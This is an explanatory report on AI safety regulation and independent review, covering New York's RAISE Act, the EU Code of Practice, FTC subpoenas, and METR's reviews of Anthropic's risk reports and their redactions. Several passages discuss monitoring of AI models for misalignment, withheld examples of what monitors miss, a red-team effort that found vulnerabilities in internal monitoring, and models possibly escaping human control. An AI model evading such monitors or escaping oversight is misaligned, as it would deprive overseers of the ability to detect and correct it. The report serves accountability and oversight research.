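Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it close to California's law. The amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Like California's law, it applies mainly to developers with revenue above $500 million and requires them to publish their safety frameworks.

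New York will give developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A faster deadline would have shortened the delay before officials heard about some of the 2026 incidents, if they met the legal definition, but it does not make developers disclose test scores they left out.

The act also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers. The office could matter more than the deadline, because officials who compare several companies' documents may notice that one has left out a test the others ran.

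### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2, 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, while Meta refused. The code's safety chapter covers models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

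A developer that signs this chapter must give the Commission's AI Office a Model Report by the time it puts a model on the EU market. The report must describe the versions that the developer offers or uses and how their risks differ. Such a description would have been useful for the "pro" modes, for which OpenAI relied on the ordinary model's results. The developer must also justify its decision to go ahead and state the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. This comes close to requiring the developer to state what test result would have changed its decision.

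The Code also requires the developer to supply at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs for each relevant evaluation, plus any particular records that shaped its understanding of a risk. Five records have a 67% chance of including an example of a fault that affects 20% of all records, but only a 14% chance if it affects 3%. The AI Office can ask for more, which makes the rule much stronger than the minimum suggests. But even a large sample can't reveal an evaluation that the developer never mentioned.

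Measure 7.1 of the Code, which Charnock and colleagues quote, requires the developer's Model Report to describe the model's past and expected uses, including any use in building, overseeing or testing models. But the duty to write a Model Report begins when a developer puts a model on the market, so a model that only the developer's own staff use will normally have no report.

The public may see only a summary, and the developer can remove sensitive material from it. The Code therefore does more to correct the beliefs of regulators than those of customers or independent researchers.

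| Rule | What triggers a report | Who sees it | What a developer can still leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, transparency report | Release of a new or substantially modified model | The public | Rejected variants, repeated runs, earlier checkpoints, all unreleased models |
| SB 53, summary on internal use | The calendar, usually every three months | State emergency officials | Most details, since the law sets no list of contents |
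| RAISE Act | Largely as in California, with incidents due in 72 hours | The public and a new state office | Much the same as in California |
| EU Code, Model Report | Putting a model on the EU market | The AI Office; the public may get a summary | Variants never offered or used, and models used only inside the company |

### The trade commission and Amodei's proposals

The US Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices without a special AI law. In October 2026, it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News reported that the agency had asked for documents on safety incidents and safeguards. Axios later reported that the agency had demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

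An inquiry doesn't show that either company broke the law. But investigators can subpoena internal results that no reporting rule requires a company to publish. A subpoena can also extend to advertising claims about ordinary performance, which SB 53 doesn't cover.

Amodei's November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposes a much stricter law. Frontier developers would have to assess risks, accept outside testing and host evaluators inside the company. The government could block dangerous training. After training a much stronger model, a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Unlike a report due at release, the wait would give testers time to examine the model before the developer used it for its most sensitive internal work. The results could still be selective if the developer chose the testers or decided which checkpoint they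 received.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic in 2026 is the best available test of whether outside review can correct a developer's account. METR has reviewed several of the risk reports in which Anthropic assesses the danger from all its models, including unreleased ones.

In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research, the risk that models could take over much of the work of building their successors. METR published its original review and an updated one, explained how they differed, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report accordingly. Readers could follow the correction because METR published its criticisms instead of sending them privately.

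Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the August report's section on misalignment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which METR published on October 20. They agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July, though only as a best guess. They based this mainly on the limits of the models' abilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

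The reviewers had read the internal version of the report, which contained examples that Anthropic withheld from the public. These examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold the examples, since describing what a monitor misses could help an attacker evade it, but leaving them out made people who read only the public report trust the monitoring too much.

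The next two reviews appeared on November 5 and concerned the speed of research. METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks to produce *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that their combined time equaled that of about two and a half full-time people, and that they held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on computing, staff numbers and unreleased models.

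METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't have been surprised by a factor near 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI's contribution to the research accounted for about 80% of the speed-up, and it was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain it.

According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's public risk report in August said that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested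 that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

The sentence in the public report agreed with Anthropic's central estimate, but it misled readers by leaving out how uncertain the estimate was and how close it was to two. If the estimate was 1.97 and could be off by a few tenths either way, the true figure had an almost 50% chance of exceeding two. Anthropic's belief that the estimate was too high lowers that chance somewhat, but the report's readers had no reason to think there was much chance.

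Nothing here proves that Anthropic meant to mislead anyone. It gave METR the private version, so it must have known that an outsider could notice the difference. A cautious drafter trying to be brief and accurate might have written the same sentence.

The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy contains an early-warning threshold for accelerated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but judged it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Five days later, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on the overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

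### What Anthropic redacted, and why

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's assessment, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still disclose that information had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that information. It published a table of what it saw but couldn't describe, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

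In the post that ETV Bharat reproduces, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but thought the risk of helping other developers go faster justified them. McCandlish wrote that METR had been completely free to form its own conclusions and that many of them matched McCandlish's. That agreement supports METR's main finding, because a company that has called for a slowdown gains little from exaggerating how fast it is speeding up.

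The redactions matter more because other experts might have reached a different conclusion from the hidden evidence. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to combine them. Infobae adds that METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress over the following 12 months. But METR had little confidence in this conclusion, and its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment. Because Anthropic redacted the details, nobody else can help resolve this uncertainty.

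METR also had to choose what to report, and it was fairly open about its choices. Its estimate of the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how it analyzed the benchmark data. When it included other developers' models, its estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR said this could be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff had guessed that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, but METR treated those answers as very weak evidence. A reviewer could have reported only the 12 to get a dramatic headline, or only the 1.1 to please the company.

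### How outside review can be selective

NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them, and that experts who spoke to Reuters saw this as a threat to independence. A company that knows which evaluators tend to be lenient can improve its results by hiring them, without influencing anyone. Suppose five qualified groups would put the chance of a serious hidden flaw at 10% on average, with a standard deviation of 3 points. By the best-of-N formula, a company that could predict their answers and hired the most lenient group would expect an estimate of about 6.5%, even if every group were honest.

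METR's criticism suggests that Anthropic didn't choose it for leniency, but an evaluator also has to consider whether the company will invite it back. METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticize redactions could affect its future access. It took no payment for the November assessment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work.

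Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) accepts that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in a company they assess. That rules out one obvious conflict of interest, but evaluators may still hope for future access or a job at the company.

Limits on access can also bias a review. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, warn that shallow access causes false negatives, in which the evaluator misses a dangerous ability that the model has. The EU Code gives three descriptions of "appropriate" access but never explains what they mean in practice, so Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access to match them.

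| Level | What the evaluator can do with the model | Information | When it might be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "best practice" | Send prompts and read the output | Minimal | A minor update, or a model with low systemic risk |
| AL2, "the state of the art" | Also see some internals, such as the probabilities of possible next words | Substantial | A release with a significant jump in ability |
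| AL3, "more innovative" | Examine all the internals and retrain the model | Comprehensive | A step change in ability, or a release decision that depends on the result |

To detect selective reporting, evaluators probably need information about the developer's testing more than access to the model's internals. A reviewer with the test logs could find out in an afternoon whether the developer tried nine other checkpoints, which complete access to one checkpoint wouldn't reveal. The paper makes a related point about keeping access to a model stable after a newer version arrives. If outsiders can repeat the tests on the same model, they can catch a developer that published only its best run.

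Deeper access creates risks. An evaluator who works for several companies could carry secrets between them, and a malicious one could misuse a model that does not refuse requests. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues think companies can manage these risks with methods from other industries, such as temporary accounts, secure reading rooms and logs of who opened which file. Deeper access can also have concrete benefits. According to Charnock's paper on internal models, David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

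Even a reviewer inside the company may not get to examine what it planned to. Midway through METR's assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR hadn't yet reached any conclusion, so Anthropic doesn't appear to have suppressed a bad result. But the public lost a check on a claim that matters to a company's reputation for safety.

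Time also limits outside evaluations. Apollo and UK AISI had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, though some outside evaluations now last more than 20 working days. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company computers and similar access to internal systems to what its own risk staff have. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and predicted that they would spend most of their capacity keeping up with internal documents.

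A small team can catch a common fault if it chooses at random what to examine, even though, as Krell says, six people can't read everything. Suppose a developer has run 300 tests and reported 30 of them selectively. A team that checks 30 tests at random has about a 96% chance of finding at least one selectively reported test. If the developer reported only one test selectively, the chance is 10%. These figures don't apply if the developer suggests which tests to check.

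### Who controls publication

If developers can block publication of outside reviews, the public record can be biased even when every review is sound. Suppose outsiders write ten reviews, six favorable and four critical, and developers block two of the critical ones. Then 75% of the published reviews are favorable, compared with 60% of all the reviews. If the blocked reviewers can announce that their reviews exist, readers will know that two are missing.

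Reuters found that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic became more open as talks went on, and it now plans three tiers of evaluators. Evaluators in the first tier need its approval to publish. Those in the second get more information and can publish without approval, although Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluators may challenge in public. The third tier, which so far includes only METR, adds access similar to an employee's, except to customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture.

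SecureBio, which is reviewing the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons, is in the first tier. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after the review. That gives SecureBio a reason to be lenient, even if Anthropic approves everything SecureBio writes. It would be better to settle the right to publish before the work starts.

The number of redactions is a poor measure of a reviewer's freedom. A reviewer with very little access may have nothing that the company wants to remove. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the October review of misalignment. It made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues say that none of their conclusions changed during Anthropic's review of the text. Anthropic redacted the November assessment heavily, but that team had seen far more confidential information than the October reviewers,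 who had worked only from Anthropic's internal report.

### Conditions for a useful review

Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, companies including Anthropic pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. But outside access doesn't guarantee useful findings, as the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) suggests. Evaluators have begun to set their own conditions. AEF-1, a 2025 standard, sets "minimum operating conditions" for outside evaluations, including enough technical access to assess the properties in question. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues note that neither AEF-1 nor the EU Code specifies which kind of access each situation requires.

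In October 2026, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, publish assessments promptly, and disclose redactions and limits on access. Private interviews are especially useful for detecting selective reporting, because an employee may mention a failed test that appears in no document. The conditions could also require that evaluators choose which tests to check and that someone other than the developer appoint them. A regulator could keep a list of qualified groups and assign them in turn, so that developers couldn't hire the most lenient one.

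Developers that sign the safety chapter of the EU Code must normally bring in qualified independent evaluators, though the developers choose them. They can do without outside evaluators if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they search early and find nobody suitable.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, doubts that better-run reviews are enough. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that talk of auditing is premature because companies rarely make safety claims precise enough to audit, and there is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Accountants can certify a company's books privately because they agree on how to count money. Cotra argues that when experts disagree about what the evidence means, standards can't develop unless the evidence is public.

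METR's November assessment, published six weeks later, supports this argument. The reviewers were independent and had unusually deep access, but the public still had to rely on their judgment of evidence that the reviewers themselves found hard to interpret. When evidence is too sensitive to publish, a second group with the same access could examine it separately and say publicly whether it agrees with the first.
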